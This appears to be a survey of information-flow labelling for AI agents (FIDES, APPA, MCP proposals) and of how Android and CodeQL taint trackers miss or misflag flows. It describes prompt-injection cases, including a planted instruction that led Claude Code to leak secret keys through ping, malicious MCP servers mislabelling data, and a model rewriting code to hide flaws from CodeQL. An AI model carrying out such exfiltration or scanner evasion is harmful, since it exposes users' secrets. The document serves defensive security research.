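Even if every developer labelled every source correctly, the labels could still spread until they no longer distinguished anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and companies including Google and NVIDIA, calls this label explosion, an extreme form of label creep. Under the cautious rule that FIDES also uses, a model's output carries the labels of everything the model has read, so eventually, the paper warns, every piece of data "is labeled as 'everything'". The paper supports information-flow control but lists it among the open research problems.

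Suppose an agent reads a web page, a salary file that only the personnel department may see, and a company holiday calendar that anyone may see. If someone then asks when the office closes for the holidays, the answer comes only from the calendar, but the agent has to treat it as untrusted and readable only by the personnel department. The check therefore blocks a harmless reply, even though the developers labeled all three sources correctly.

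The paper suggests three directions for research. One is to replace all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Another is to remove or change one input and measure how the model's choice of actions changes. The third is to trace influence inside the model. The first two would give up some of the certainty that makes label checks attractive, because an estimate may be wrong about the one input an attacker controls.

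The paper includes labels in the trusted computing base, the set of components that a security argument assumes to be correct, but generally excludes tools and their outputs. An MCP server that labels its own results doesn't fit this division well, because the client treats the text as untrusted but has to trust the label that the same server attached to it.

Experienced developers also make wrong declarations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had let `ping` run without approval. `ping` checks whether another computer responds, and it finds that computer by first sending its name to a directory server. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys and ping a name containing them, which sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled.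 In taint-tracking terms, the developers had failed to list `ping` as a sink.

### Using labels that are incomplete

Some developers take a position between relying on labels and ignoring them. The blog post itself says that hints "don't need to be perfectly trustworthy" if the software that applies the rules also checks other signals. In an example from Microsoft, the client infers cautious labels for a server that supplies none. It assumes that everything in the arguments to a tool may reappear in the tool's result, marks the results of open-world tools as untrusted, and marks the results of tools that require a login as private. The client can observe whether a tool requires a login, but it still relies on the developer to say honestly whether a tool is open-world.

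*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) develops the middle position in more detail. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra) is a system that checks an agent's tool calls and can work with tools that have no labels yet.

An APPA label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is a level on a trust scale, such as suspicious < trusted. When the agent reads data with another label, the two combine as

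(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

The reader lists combine as in FIDES, and the lower trust level applies. The researchers prove that a run can tighten its label at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of people and |T| the number of trust levels. With five people and two levels, the limit is six. At that limit, nobody is allowed to read the data and all of it is treated as suspicious, so label creep can still do harm.

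A tool with no label contributes the value Unknown, which is not a middle level between suspicious and trusted. APPA separately records the label it has established so far and the sources whose labels are missing, and it lets the data move on. Microsoft's framework treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public.

The missing label matters only when a check depends on it, for instance when the agent is about to email the data to someone. APPA then runs a cast, which is code that the system's deployer has registered to work out the label. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may give. If no suitable cast exists, or if the cast returns a label above its ceiling, the check fails and the call does not go ahead.

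Suppose an unlabelled tool returns a suspicious document that only Ana may read. A cast looks up the sharing settings, and its ceiling is ({Ana, Ben}, suspicious).

| The cast returns | What APPA does |
|---|---|
| ({Ana}, suspicious) | Accepts the correct label |
| ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | Rejects the label because it exceeds the ceiling |
| ({Ana, Ben}, suspicious) | Accepts a wrong label that would let the agent send Ben the document |

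The researchers prove that leaving labels blank never lets through a call that a complete set of labels would have blocked. But the proof depends on each cast returning a label at least as strict as the one in the complete set, which doesn't happen in the last row of the table. Even then, the ceiling prevents the agent from sending the document to anyone besides Ana and Ben.

### Checks before and after a call

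APPA makes one check before a tool runs and another after. The first uses the tool's contract, which declares what label the tool's result will have, what the tool changes, and what must be true before the agent may call it. APPA combines the current label with the declared one and applies the rules to the combination.

The order matters when one tool both reads and sends. Kravchenko and colleagues use the example of a tool that reads a confidential financial ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so its label allows both internal and external readers, and a check on that label would allow the email. But the contract declares that the ledger is for internal readers only.

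{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}

The lawyer is not in the combined set, so APPA blocks the call before the tool reads or sends anything.

The second check examines the actual result before the model sees it, in case the result doesn't match the contract. It can keep unexpected data from the model, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent. If the developer had declared the ledger public, the first check would have passed, and the ledger would have left the company before the second check ran.

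When APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways to continue. Reading more data never helps, because it can't loosen a label. A person or program with the necessary authority can approve that exact call once, or a registered tool can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also read untrusted material in a separate branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that it later discards. A branch that sorts bug reports, for example, might return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name, each in a fixed format. As with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, an attacker can still falsify these values but cannot hide instructions in them.

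### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of attacks on agents, and 20 office tasks from Bench-Corp, which they designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms. They ran each task five times with ordinary prompts and five times with "chaos" prompts, which encouraged the model to follow planted instructions. APPA's full protection was on in 1,320 episodes. The others tested alternatives, including agents with the protection off and two configurations of FIDES that the researchers set up.

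The table compares APPA with the simpler FIDES configuration, which tracks labels and checks sinks but does not hide data from the model. The ranges cover the three models.

| Test | Tasks completed, APPA | Attacks succeeding, APPA | Tasks completed, FIDES | Attacks succeeding, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, ordinary prompts | 64.2–75.8% | 0% | 55.8–72.5% | 0–0.8% |
| AgentThreatBench, chaos prompts | 69.2–76.7% | 0% | 60.8–74.2% | 25.0–30.8% |
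| Bench-Corp, ordinary prompts | 87–90% | 0% | 41–42% | 30–34% |
| Bench-Corp, chaos prompts | 89–91% | 0% | 36–45% | 26–35% |

APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the condition, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in the 1,320 protected episodes. If those episodes were independent, the true attack success rate would probably be below about 0.23%. But the episodes are repetitions of 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than that figure suggests about new kinds of attack.

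The comparison with FIDES is mostly a comparison of policies. The FIDES policies did not express many of the rules in Bench-Corp, such as sending a release announcement only once or getting approval from a particular person. A set of AgentThreatBench tasks about the agent's memory shows the effect of one gap in a policy. The researchers' FIDES policy did not check data passing from memory to the user. With ordinary prompts, that configuration completed all 150 episodes, while APPA completed 71. With chaos prompts, 103 of 150 attacks got past this FIDES policy.

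APPA completes many more tasks because it gives agents ways to continue after a block. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without separate branches and 35% without the suggested ways to continue. No attacks succeeded with either feature removed. These results support the claim that agents can recover from strict labels.

APPA "assumes accurate contracts", so it gives no information about wrong labels. Treating a blank label as Unknown protects the agent, but if a developer fills in the wrong label, the agent gets the wrong check.

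### SEP-1913: labels on individual results

An MCP tool annotation applies to every call of a tool, although the same tool may return a public page one minute and a private one the next. SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity labels to individual results. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the route for major changes to MCP.) Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises the propagation rules as follows:

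- sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall
- a yes-or-no warning on any input carries over to the output
- the record of where data came from keeps growing.

These rules closely resemble Denning's rule, and they make some errors persist. If a server wrongly marks one result as highly sensitive, the whole session stays marked as highly sensitive. If it marks a secret as harmless, no later step corrects the label.

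An experimental Python toolkit shows what developers would have to declare. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a code submission by kapil8811, lists labels for types of data (health records, personal data, financial data and passwords), for where data comes from and goes, and for how serious a tool's effects could be. The examples include a medical clinic's server with eight annotated tools.

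GitHub's MCP server already labels individual results, using a general-purpose metadata field that MCP provides. Clients that haven't been adapted ignore the field. GitHub's developers explain each label in code documentation on pkg.go.dev. A list of software releases from a public repository is labeled public unless it includes a draft, which only people with write access can see. The list of a repository's collaborators is labeled private even if the repository is public. All items in a search result share one label, because once they are in the agent's context, the model can copy them anywhere together.

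The developers have added these labels gradually, as the middle view recommends. In May 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the package had one labelling function, for the user's own profile. A later version has 17.

Microsoft and GitHub describe even these labels differently. Microsoft's account of the server describes both files and issues from private repositories as trusted. GitHub's documentation describes issue text as always untrusted, because an attacker could have written it. The two accounts may refer to different versions. Under Microsoft's description, an agent could read an instruction planted in a private repository's issue, still count as trusted, and go on to change files.

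SEP-1913 has not become part of the standard. It is not among the 36 accepted or final proposals listed in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists it as a draft, meaning it has a sponsor and is under informal review. The charter sets up a group to study annotations, led by Morrow and Reichel, which can recommend changes but not adopt them. One of the group's open questions is whether results should carry annotations at all. Microsoft plans to seek agreement on its own proposal, covering both labels and policies.

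### Where the views part

Every system described so far depends on correct labels. Microsoft argues that developers can label all of an agent's tools because there are a limited number of them. Spahr-Summers and Hosmer doubted that a client could know whether a stranger's labels were true, and the disagreement over private GitHub issues suggests that even honest experts may label the same thing differently. APPA needs fewer labels at the start, but it relies just as heavily on those it has. The error rate among real labels would show how much of this doubt is justified.

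People also disagree about label propagation. FIDES and APPA keep some data away from the main model so that cautious labels block less work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats tracking labels accurately through a model as an unsolved problem. How serious this problem is depends on how often agents need to read sensitive or untrusted data directly, and on how much harmless work the resulting labels block.

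Label-based security also depends on how people respond when a check gets in their way. Microsoft expects labels to reduce the number of approval requests, since constant requests make people less vigilant. According to the MCP blog post, however, developers of autonomous agents already see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. Users currently have to switch on label support in GitHub's server and command-line agent, and even accurate labels won't protect them if they switch it off after a few blocked tasks.

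The remaining dispute is over who should write the labels. A tool's developer knows what data the tool returns but may be careless or dishonest. The company that runs the agent has more reason to be careful but may not know how the tool works. IBM Research, in the summary of a talk on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), notes that information-flow systems usually rely on labels written by hand, and one alternative is to have software infer them. Whoever writes the labels may have to rewrite them, because a server's developer can change a tool after a company has approved it. The MCP security group has the question of how to handle such changes on its agenda.

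## What taint trackers missed and wrongly flagged in real programs

A correct label gives no protection if the tracker loses it before the data reaches the sink. Zhang and colleagues tested this step almost in isolation by identifying the sources and sinks their Android test apps used and scoring each tracker on those alone. Most of the errors they counted therefore arose between source and sink, as the tracker passed labels from one piece of data to the next.

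### Three trackers on small test apps

FlowDroid, Amandroid and DroidSafe are open-source static trackers that look for private data leaving a phone. The researchers, none of whom had helped build these tools, tested them mainly on DroidBench, a collection of small apps that each pose a particular difficulty, such as telling one position in an array from another. They used 158 of these apps, which by their count contain 158 real flows.

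| Tracker | Real flows found | Real flows missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 113 | 45 | 15 | 88% | 72% | 79% |
| Amandroid | 89 | 69 | 45 | 66% | 56% | 61% |
| DroidSafe | 140 | 18 | 20 | 88% | 89% | 88% |

FlowDroid missed 45 of the 158 flows, so it found 113. Its scores follow from that:

precision = 113 / (113 + 15) ≈ 88%

recall = 113 / 158 ≈ 72%

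F-measure = 2 × 0.88 × 0.72 / (0.88 + 0.72) ≈ 79%

FlowDroid's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. By default, this version filtered out some flows between different parts of an app, which lowered its F-measure to 33%. FlowDroid's developers advised the researchers to switch the filter off, and removed it from later versions.

### How a tracker loses or misplaces a mark

The researchers examined each error and found the cause of all but three. Three short programs, simplified from theirs, show the main types.

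In the first, the program looks up a method by its name while it is running.

```
c = Class.forName("android.telephony.TelephonyManager")
m = c.getMethod("getDeviceId")
id = m.invoke(manager)        // source
Log.v("id", id)               // sink
```

`getDeviceId` is on the list of sources, but FlowDroid searches the code for direct calls to the listed methods. Here the name appears only as text, so FlowDroid never marks `id` and misses the leak. This problem accounts for 13 of its 45 misses. DroidSafe handles this program correctly, but it missed 13 flows in apps that get the class from an object, which FlowDroid can follow.

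The second program adds a password to a web request.

```
password = field.getText()                                   // source
query = builder.appendQueryParameter("password", password)
writer.write(query)                                          // sink
```

`appendQueryParameter` is an Android method, and FlowDroid had no summary of it. For such methods, FlowDroid by default marks the result if the object the method is called on is marked, and ignores marks on the arguments. `builder` is unmarked and the password is an argument, so `query` stays unmarked and FlowDroid does not report that the password leaves the phone.

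Amandroid's default rule is broader, and it fails on the third program.

```
id = getDeviceId()                    // source
length = SHORT
Toast.makeText(this, id, length)      // shows a pop-up message
Log.i("TAG", length)                  // sink, but nothing leaks
```

If one argument of an unfamiliar Android method is marked, Amandroid marks all the others too. For example, a program might pass the phone's identity number to a method that shows a pop-up, along with `length`, a fixed number that sets how long the pop-up stays on screen. After the call, Amandroid treats `length` as if it held the identity number and raises an alarm when the program logs it. This rule caused 22 of Amandroid's 45 false alarms on DroidBench. Sixteen false alarms disappeared when the researchers repackaged the apps with a different tool, which changed how the code used variables inside loops but not what the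 apps did.

Amandroid's rule would have caught the password in the second program, and FlowDroid's rule would have avoided the false alarm in the third. Neither rule is right for every method, and FlowDroid's narrower rule also causes false alarms. In one real app, a screen object stored a password in one of its fields, and the program then got the app's name from the same object. Because the object contained marked data, FlowDroid marked the name as well.

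### The same trackers on apps from Google Play

The researchers' second test used 25 apps from the Google Play store. Nineteen were ordinary apps with a login screen, including Airbnb, Yelp and Tripadvisor, and six were spyware. Each run could take up to three days and use 256 gigabytes of memory. The researchers left out DroidSafe, whose developers warn users not to expect accurate results on large apps.

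FlowDroid crashed on ten apps and ran out of memory on another. In the remaining 14, it found expected flows in only two. It reported 21 flows in total, of which 19 were real, giving a precision of 90% and a recall of 23% (19 of 82).

Even 23% overstates how well FlowDroid did, because the list of 82 flows included some that FlowDroid itself had found. The researchers first listed 68 flows by hand, then added 14 more real flows that FlowDroid reported in a single app, where users type card numbers and other details into forms. FlowDroid found five of the original 68, or about 7%. One was a password sent from a login screen, and the other four were locations sent by a spyware app.

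The 63 misses had these causes:

| Cause | Flows missed |
|---|---|
| FlowDroid crashed or ran out of memory | 19 |
| FlowDroid had no correct summary of an Android method | 22 |
| The app saved the data in its settings store and read it back later | 16 |
| FlowDroid did not find the code that runs when the user presses a button | 4 |
| The app created an object by name while running | 2 |

The researchers trace 21 of the 22 misses caused by Android methods to the pattern in the password example, where a mark on an argument should have passed to the result. They point out that an error count can mislead because one gap in a tool may produce many misses.

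Amandroid was unusable because its results changed between identical runs. On one app with a single expected flow, it reported 0, 3, 20, 28 and 43 flows in identical runs on the same machine. On another app, the number ranged from 118 to 275. The researchers asked its developers for an explanation, got no reply, and dropped the tool from the rest of the comparison.

Developers had tuned the trackers to difficulties covered by existing tests. FlowDroid's summaries were accurate for every Android method in the small test apps, but the real apps used other methods. About 90% of Google Play apps contain at least one fragment, a reusable piece of a screen, but DroidBench has only two apps devoted to fragments. FlowDroid missed the password in one real app because it overlooked a button inside a fragment.

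The sample is small and consists of older apps because Amandroid could not read newer ones, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about Android apps in general. The causes of the errors are more informative, because programs routinely save a value and read it back, or put a password into a web request.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Each tracker's developers had already published DroidBench scores, usually for an earlier version or a selection of its apps. The last column below leaves out 50 apps added or changed since DroidBench's previous version.

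| Tracker | F-measure published by its developers | Independent F-measure, 158 apps | Independent F-measure, older apps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | 89% (35 apps) | 79% | 84% |
| Amandroid | 81% (39 apps), later 96% (18 apps) | 61% | 65% |
| DroidSafe | 91% (94 apps) | 88% | 92% |

On the older apps, DroidSafe matched its published score and FlowDroid came close to its own. Amandroid did not match its published score, although the versions and the choice of apps differ too much for an exact comparison.

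The developers' scores were highest on tests they had written themselves. DroidSafe's team reported 100% for DroidSafe and 48% for FlowDroid on 40 apps the team had written. Amandroid's team reported 100% for Amandroid and 56% for FlowDroid on 16 apps of its own. DroidRA is an add-on that helps trackers follow calls made by name. Its team reported that it raised FlowDroid's recall from 8% to 92% on 13 apps, nine of which the team had written. When Zhang and colleagues ran DroidRA with a newer FlowDroid on the larger test set, it made no difference, because the newer version could already handle the simple cases and DroidRA could not handle the hard ones.

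An earlier independent comparison was more favorable to the trackers. In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) ran six of them, including these three, on 235 small test apps and 30 real ones. They called the results "largely positive" and could reproduce most of the published scores. Four of the six tools lacked some of the features or accuracy their developers had promised.

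Part of the difference from the later study comes from the set of flows used to score the trackers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pauck and colleagues judged only flows in the real apps that at least two of the trackers had reported. This gave them 22 real flows and four false ones, and it meant that a leak every tracker missed could not count against any of them.

Pauck and colleagues also found a weakness in how developers had scored their own tools. DroidBench gives only the number of leaks in each app, so a tracker that reports one wrong flow in an app with one leak gets a perfect score. That number was wrong for at least one app. Studies of real apps often had no list of true leaks to check against and only counted reports, which makes a tracker with many false alarms look good.

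### A newer tracker on known flaws

The versions of the Android trackers that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2016 to 2019. *Mystra* presents a newer dynamic tracker, Shar, and tests it on known flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Each test ran an existing exploit and checked whether Shar raised an alarm at a dangerous operation. *Mystra* reports that Shar caught 471 of 493 flaws, a recall of 95.5%. Shar caught all 167 flaws that let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder, and 172 of the 190 that let an attacker tamper with the properties that JavaScript objects share.

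In 16 of the 22 misses, a package took a marked object apart and built new values from its pieces, and Shar lost the marks on the pieces. In two others, the attacker's data determined only where the program wrote, and the value it wrote was a constant. The last four involved timing problems or a code parser that lost the mark.

Shar caught 132 of the 136 flaws of the two kinds that NodeMedic-FINE, an older dynamic tracker, also covers, while NodeMedic-FINE caught 87. But running a known exploit avoids a problem that static trackers face, which is finding the dangerous path through the program.

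To check for false alarms, the developers ran the same exploits on corrected versions of 141 packages, and Shar raised no alarms. This shows that it can distinguish a repaired package from a vulnerable one, but each test used a single attack that no longer worked. None covered ordinary use, in which harmless outside data reaches sinks all the time. Even if these runs were a fair sample of harmless flows, zero alarms in 141 would be compatible with a false positive rate of about 2%. When attacks are rare, even a rate of about 1% would make most alarms false.

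Shar fully detected 11 of the 12 attacks on server applications. The exception was the attack on n8n, a workflow application with 8,772 files. In that attack, an outsider submits a form and n8n saves the text in a database, then later reads it back and runs it as code. Shar followed the text into the database but lost the mark there, so it never connected the form to the code that ran. Two of its five alarms on n8n were also false, because n8n merged the attacker's text and its own internal data into one object and the mark spread to both. In all 12 attacks, the developers had marked the incoming web request by hand, so the source label was correct from the start.

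### CodeQL on real vulnerabilities

Static tools in everyday use still miss many vulnerabilities. *QLCoder* (2025) reports that CodeQL's standard rules found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities, with an average precision of 5.5%. Two other analysers, Snyk and SpotBugs, found fewer. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites an earlier study in which six static analysers for C missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real programs.

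Cao and colleagues ran their rewriting experiment on 172 flows that CodeQL reported in real JavaScript packages. A language model rewrote one function in each flow in three ways. They gave the model the alert but no information about how CodeQL works. For 26.2% of the flows, at least one rewrite removed the alert but left the flaw in place. Model fees came to about 51 cents for each flow that CodeQL stopped reporting.

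Seventy rewrites silenced an alert, each by exploiting one of seven gaps in CodeQL's summaries of library functions. In 64 of them, CodeQL had a summary for the function, but it was incomplete. The largest gap, which accounts for 43 of the 70, concerns the standard function for splitting up a web address. CodeQL carries the taint mark from the address to the part after the question mark but not to the path before it. If a program uses that path as a file name, an attacker can choose which file it opens and CodeQL raises no alert.

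When the researchers asked the same model to tidy up the same functions without showing it the alert, the tracker still reported every flow. Ordinary editing seems to hide few flows from a tracker, but someone trying to silence an alert can quickly find a gap. A second tracker would help only partly, because 53% of the silencing rewrites that could be tested on three tools got past all three.

CodeQL's false alarms have other causes. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) examines the ten CodeQL rules that produced the most false alarms on 167 versions of Java projects, each containing a known vulnerability. These rules reported 52,024 paths and code locations that did not match the known vulnerability, and eight that did. The ratio overstates the problem for CodeQL as a whole, because it covers only the noisiest rules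 and some of the unmatched reports may be real flaws that nobody has recorded.

The researchers reviewed 500 false alarms by hand. In 36.6%, CodeQL failed to recognize a check that made the data safe, such as code that confirms a file is inside an allowed folder before opening it. Another 29.4% were in places where the flow was harmless, such as test code. In 27.6%, CodeQL lacked information about whom the program trusts, for example when a project has its own login system. Better propagation would not have helped in these last two groups, 57% of the total, because CodeQL needed facts about the project that only the people working on it were likely to know.

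Sajadi and colleagues then wrote extra rules to remove alarms that matched the patterns they had found. These extra rules removed 81.8% of the alarms they had reviewed but only 15.8% of all alarms from the ten rules, and they also hid one of the eight true reports. Much of what makes a flow harmless in one project does not apply in other projects.

### Catching everything by blocking whatever is uncertain

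A tracker can reach perfect recall if its developers accept enough false alarms. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker called HealGuard. When a program crashes, a language model writes code that repairs the program's data so the program can keep running. HealGuard treats everything this repair code changes as untrusted, and guards operations that developers have chosen to protect, such as deleting a file.

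HealGuard's static stage looks for a path from the changed data to a protected operation. Its dynamic stage checks the operation just before it runs, and blocks the operation unless it can establish that the important input is independent of the repair. In one example, the program passed a changed value to a function in an outside library and then used the result. HealGuard could not trace what the library did with the value, so it blocked the operation.

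The researchers tested HealGuard on 684 simulated cases, half of them unsafe, and on 265 real repairs that they labelled by hand. They built the simulated cases from records of real repairs.

| Test | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static stage, simulated cases | 177 of 342 | 12 of 342 | 93.7% |
| Dynamic stage, simulated cases left over | 165 of 165 | 222 of 330 | 42.6% |
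| Both stages, simulated cases | 342 of 342 | 234 of 342 | 59.4% |
| Both stages, real repairs | 17 of 17 | 49 of 248 | 25.8% |

The dynamic stage's 100% recall comes more from its rule for uncertain cases than from accurate tracking. The real repairs included only 17 unsafe cases, so the true recall on real repairs could be as low as about 84%.

The last two rows show how the share of unsafe cases affects precision. HealGuard wrongly blocked 20% of safe cases on the real repairs, compared with 68% in the simulation, but its precision still fell by more than half because only 6% of the real repairs were unsafe. If half of them had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 83%.

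### Which of these errors agents inherit

Some of the Android trackers' worst problems should not arise in an agent. FlowDroid had to work out from the code alone which methods an app might call, and it crashed or missed a button while doing so. An agent's framework makes every tool call itself, so it has the tool's name and arguments each time. It also checks the actual run, so it doesn't need to predict which runs are possible. An exception is a tool that lets the agent run its own programs or shell commands. The framework can't monitor the many operations inside that single call, and marks can disappear there in all the ways they did on Android.

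Unfamiliar functions are a larger problem for agents than for phone apps, because nobody can write a correct summary of a language model, while one for `appendQueryParameter` would take a few minutes. FIDES uses a cautious rule that combines the labels of all the model's input. This is close to Amandroid's rule for unfamiliar methods and HealGuard's rule for uncertain inputs, both of which produced many false alarms. The record suggests that agents using this rule will lose few labels inside the model but will block a good deal of harmless work.

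Tools need summaries as well. A translation tool returns a version of whatever the agent sends it, so its result should carry the label of its input. If the developer instead gives every result the same fixed label, such as "trusted", an attacker's text loses its untrusted label when it is translated. CodeQL's problems with web addresses suggest that such mistakes will also occur in carefully described tools.

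Agents are also likely to repeat taint trackers' errors when they store data. FlowDroid lost track of 16 flows that went through a settings store, and Shar lost track of the n8n attack when it went through a database. An agent also passes data through storage when it copies text from a web page into its notes and reads them the next day. The text keeps its label only if the notes tool saves the two together.

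The drop from DroidBench to Google Play is also a reason for caution about results on AgentDojo, where the researchers who tested FIDES knew the position of every attack when they assigned the labels. Like DroidBench, agent benchmarks are small and public, and developers can adjust their systems to them. But the size of FlowDroid's drop is not a good estimate for agents, since much of it came from crashes and features peculiar to Android.

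In the Google Play test, 47 of the 82 expected flows were in spyware, and FlowDroid found four of those 47. Most of the misses that the researchers could explain came from everyday uses of Android, even though spyware authors have a reason to hide what their programs do. An attacker who emails an agent has less control than a spyware author, because the attacker can change only the text and not the code that labels it. Someone who writes a malicious MCP server does control that code, so the server can read a secret from one argument and return it in any form under a harmless label. The agent's tracker does not record any of the steps in between.

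## How much of the error came from wrong lists of sources and sinks

A tracker can miss a leak because its lists omit the source or sink, or because it loses the taint mark between them. Zhang and colleagues scored every tracker on the right sources and sinks, so they could not compare these causes. Luo, Pauck and colleagues (2021) separated them in *TaintBench* by running the same tracker on the same apps and changing only the lists. They used malicious Android apps whose leaks they had first documented by hand.

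### Finding the real flows in 39 malicious apps

The apps come from Contagio, a collection of 344 pieces of Android malware. Only 58 came with a description of what the app did. The researchers converted these apps back into source code and dropped 16 whose developers had made the code unreadable, for example by renaming everything to single letters. They documented flows in 39 of the remaining 42.

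Two people sat at one computer and read each app's code alongside its description. If the description said the app monitored incoming text messages, they started at the methods that read text messages and followed the data from there. A third person then reviewed each flow and agreed with the pair about 97% of the time. The researchers kept the 149 flows that all three confirmed.

They had first planned to run existing trackers and check the results. They dropped that plan because three trackers together reported 21,623 flows and still missed thefts that the descriptions mentioned, such as the theft of banking details.

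The researchers then gave FlowDroid and Amandroid the sources and sinks from the 149 flows and ran both trackers on all 39 apps. The trackers found 100 more flows, of which the researchers judged 54 real and 46 false. The benchmark therefore has 203 real flows. The scoring software counts only 186 of them, along with 35 of the false ones, because it treats flows as the same if their sources and sinks look identical in the converted code.

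### One tracker, three sets of lists

FlowDroid's default lists had 89 sources and 133 sinks but included only 12 of the benchmark's 44 sources and 8 of its 44 sinks. Luo and colleagues ran an April 2017 version of FlowDroid with these lists, then with one pair of lists covering the whole benchmark, and then with separate lists for each app.

| Lists | Real flows found (of 186) | Recall | False flows reported (of 35) | Precision |
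|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 26 | 14% | 0 | 100% |
| Fitted to the benchmark | 84 | 45% | 10 | 89% |
| Fitted to each app | 102 | 55% | 11 | 90% |

FlowDroid missed 160 flows with its default lists of sources and sinks. With lists fitted to each app, it found 76 of those flows (48%) but still missed the other 84.

This probably overstates what better lists can do, because 54 of the benchmark's real flows were included only because a tracker with fitted lists reported them. If all 54 were among the 76 recovered flows, better lists recovered only 22 of the 106 missed flows that people had found by hand, or 21%. Better lists alone could therefore fix between about a fifth and a half of the misses.

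Tracking errors alone may not have caused the rest. A flow can have a missing label and also be too hard for FlowDroid to follow, in which case it stays among the 84 even with perfect lists. The study did not count these flows, but their number can be roughly estimated. FlowDroid could follow 55% of all flows when the labels were right. If it did equally well on the flows that its default lists covered, then those lists covered about 47 flows, of which it found 26.

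| | FlowDroid can follow the data | FlowDroid can't follow the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default lists cover the flow | 26 | about 21 | about 47 |
| Default lists don't cover the flow | 76 | about 63 | about 139 |
| Total | 102 | 84 | 186 |

On this estimate, perfect tracking with the default lists would have recovered only about 21 flows, while better lists alone would have recovered 76. Fixing both would have recovered all 160. A team that improved only its tracking engine would have seen little benefit until someone corrected the lists.

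The precision figures are less reliable than the recall figures. Only the 35 false flows documented in the benchmark count against a tracker, and the researchers collected those from runs with fitted lists of sources and sinks. In one fake banking app, FlowDroid's default lists produced 23 reports, 13 of them false. The benchmark documents no false flows for that app, so a tracker can raise many false alarms there and still score perfect precision.

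Amandroid found two real flows with its default lists of sources and sinks and 31 with lists fitted to the benchmark, but the number of false flows it reported also rose, from two to 19. Even with the fitted lists, it found only 17% of the real flows.

Fitted lists made little difference on DroidBench, the set of small test apps. FlowDroid found 89 of 163 flows with its default lists and 96 with fitted ones, so the fitted lists recovered seven of the 74 flows it had missed. A developer who tested only on DroidBench would conclude that the default lists were nearly complete.

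TaintBench may err in the other direction and exaggerate the problem, since it contains only malware. Malware writers have a reason to use methods that trackers don't watch, which developers of ordinary apps usually lack.

### Extra entries that hide real flows

The lists fitted to the whole benchmark already contained every source and sink that FlowDroid needed. Yet it found 18 more flows when the researchers removed the entries that were irrelevant to each app. They traced one such case in a newer version of FlowDroid, which in simplified form looks like this:

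```
data = source1()
sink2(data)
sink1(data)
```

When both sinks were on the list, FlowDroid reported the flow from `source1` to `sink2` but not the one to `sink1`. The researchers think FlowDroid stops following data once the data reaches a listed sink. If `sink2` writes to a harmless log and `sink1` sends the data to a stranger, a reviewer would see only the harmless flow and miss the theft.

Removing entries from the list can also hide flows. The newer version found one flow to a sink only when the list also included the corresponding sink in a parent of the app's class. FlowDroid's results vary slightly between identical runs, which could explain a difference of one or two flows but is less likely to explain a difference of 18.

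The newer version, from January 2019, found 16, 41 and 43 flows with the three sets of lists, roughly half as many as the older one, partly because it failed on nine of the 39 apps. On DroidBench it was within two flows of the older version, so its developers could easily have overlooked the decline.

The 43 flows FlowDroid found amount to a recall of 23%. Zhang and colleagues measured the same recall for the same version on apps from Google Play, also with the right sources and sinks. The exact match is a coincidence, since the apps were different and FlowDroid crashed on many of them in both studies. But in both, correct labels were far from sufficient for finding the flows.

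Some of the remaining misses occurred because FlowDroid failed to detect that certain code could run. When the researchers stripped each app down to the code around a documented flow, the older version of FlowDroid found eight flows that it had missed in the full apps.

### Eleven wrong entries on a short list

Wrong lists also cause false alarms. Luo, Bodden and Späth (2019), in *A Qualitative Analysis of Android Taint-Analysis Results*, ran FlowDroid on 2,000 randomly chosen apps from two app stores, and it reported 28,176 flows in 1,022 of the apps. Eleven of the 47 hand-picked sources on FlowDroid's default list turned out to be wrong, and these accounted for 7,767 of the reported flows, or 28%.

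One of them, `obtainMessage`, creates a new, empty message, which has nothing to leak. Another, `openConnection`, prepares a connection to a web address without opening it. FlowDroid treated the resulting object as private data and raised an alarm when the app filled in routine details such as the browser name.

The researchers also identified 978 false alarms caused by tracking, in which FlowDroid treated a whole object as marked because one of its fields held a secret. Zhang and colleagues also found this error. Wrong list entries caused about eight times as many of the identified false alarms as tracking did. This comparison covers only the patterns the researchers looked for, and the 28,176 reports probably include other false alarms.

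FlowDroid's maintainers removed the wrong entries when the researchers pointed them out. By then, other researchers had cited the FlowDroid paper more than 1,000 times. A brief search turned up nine papers whose authors had used the wrong entries without mentioning a check for the resulting false alarms.

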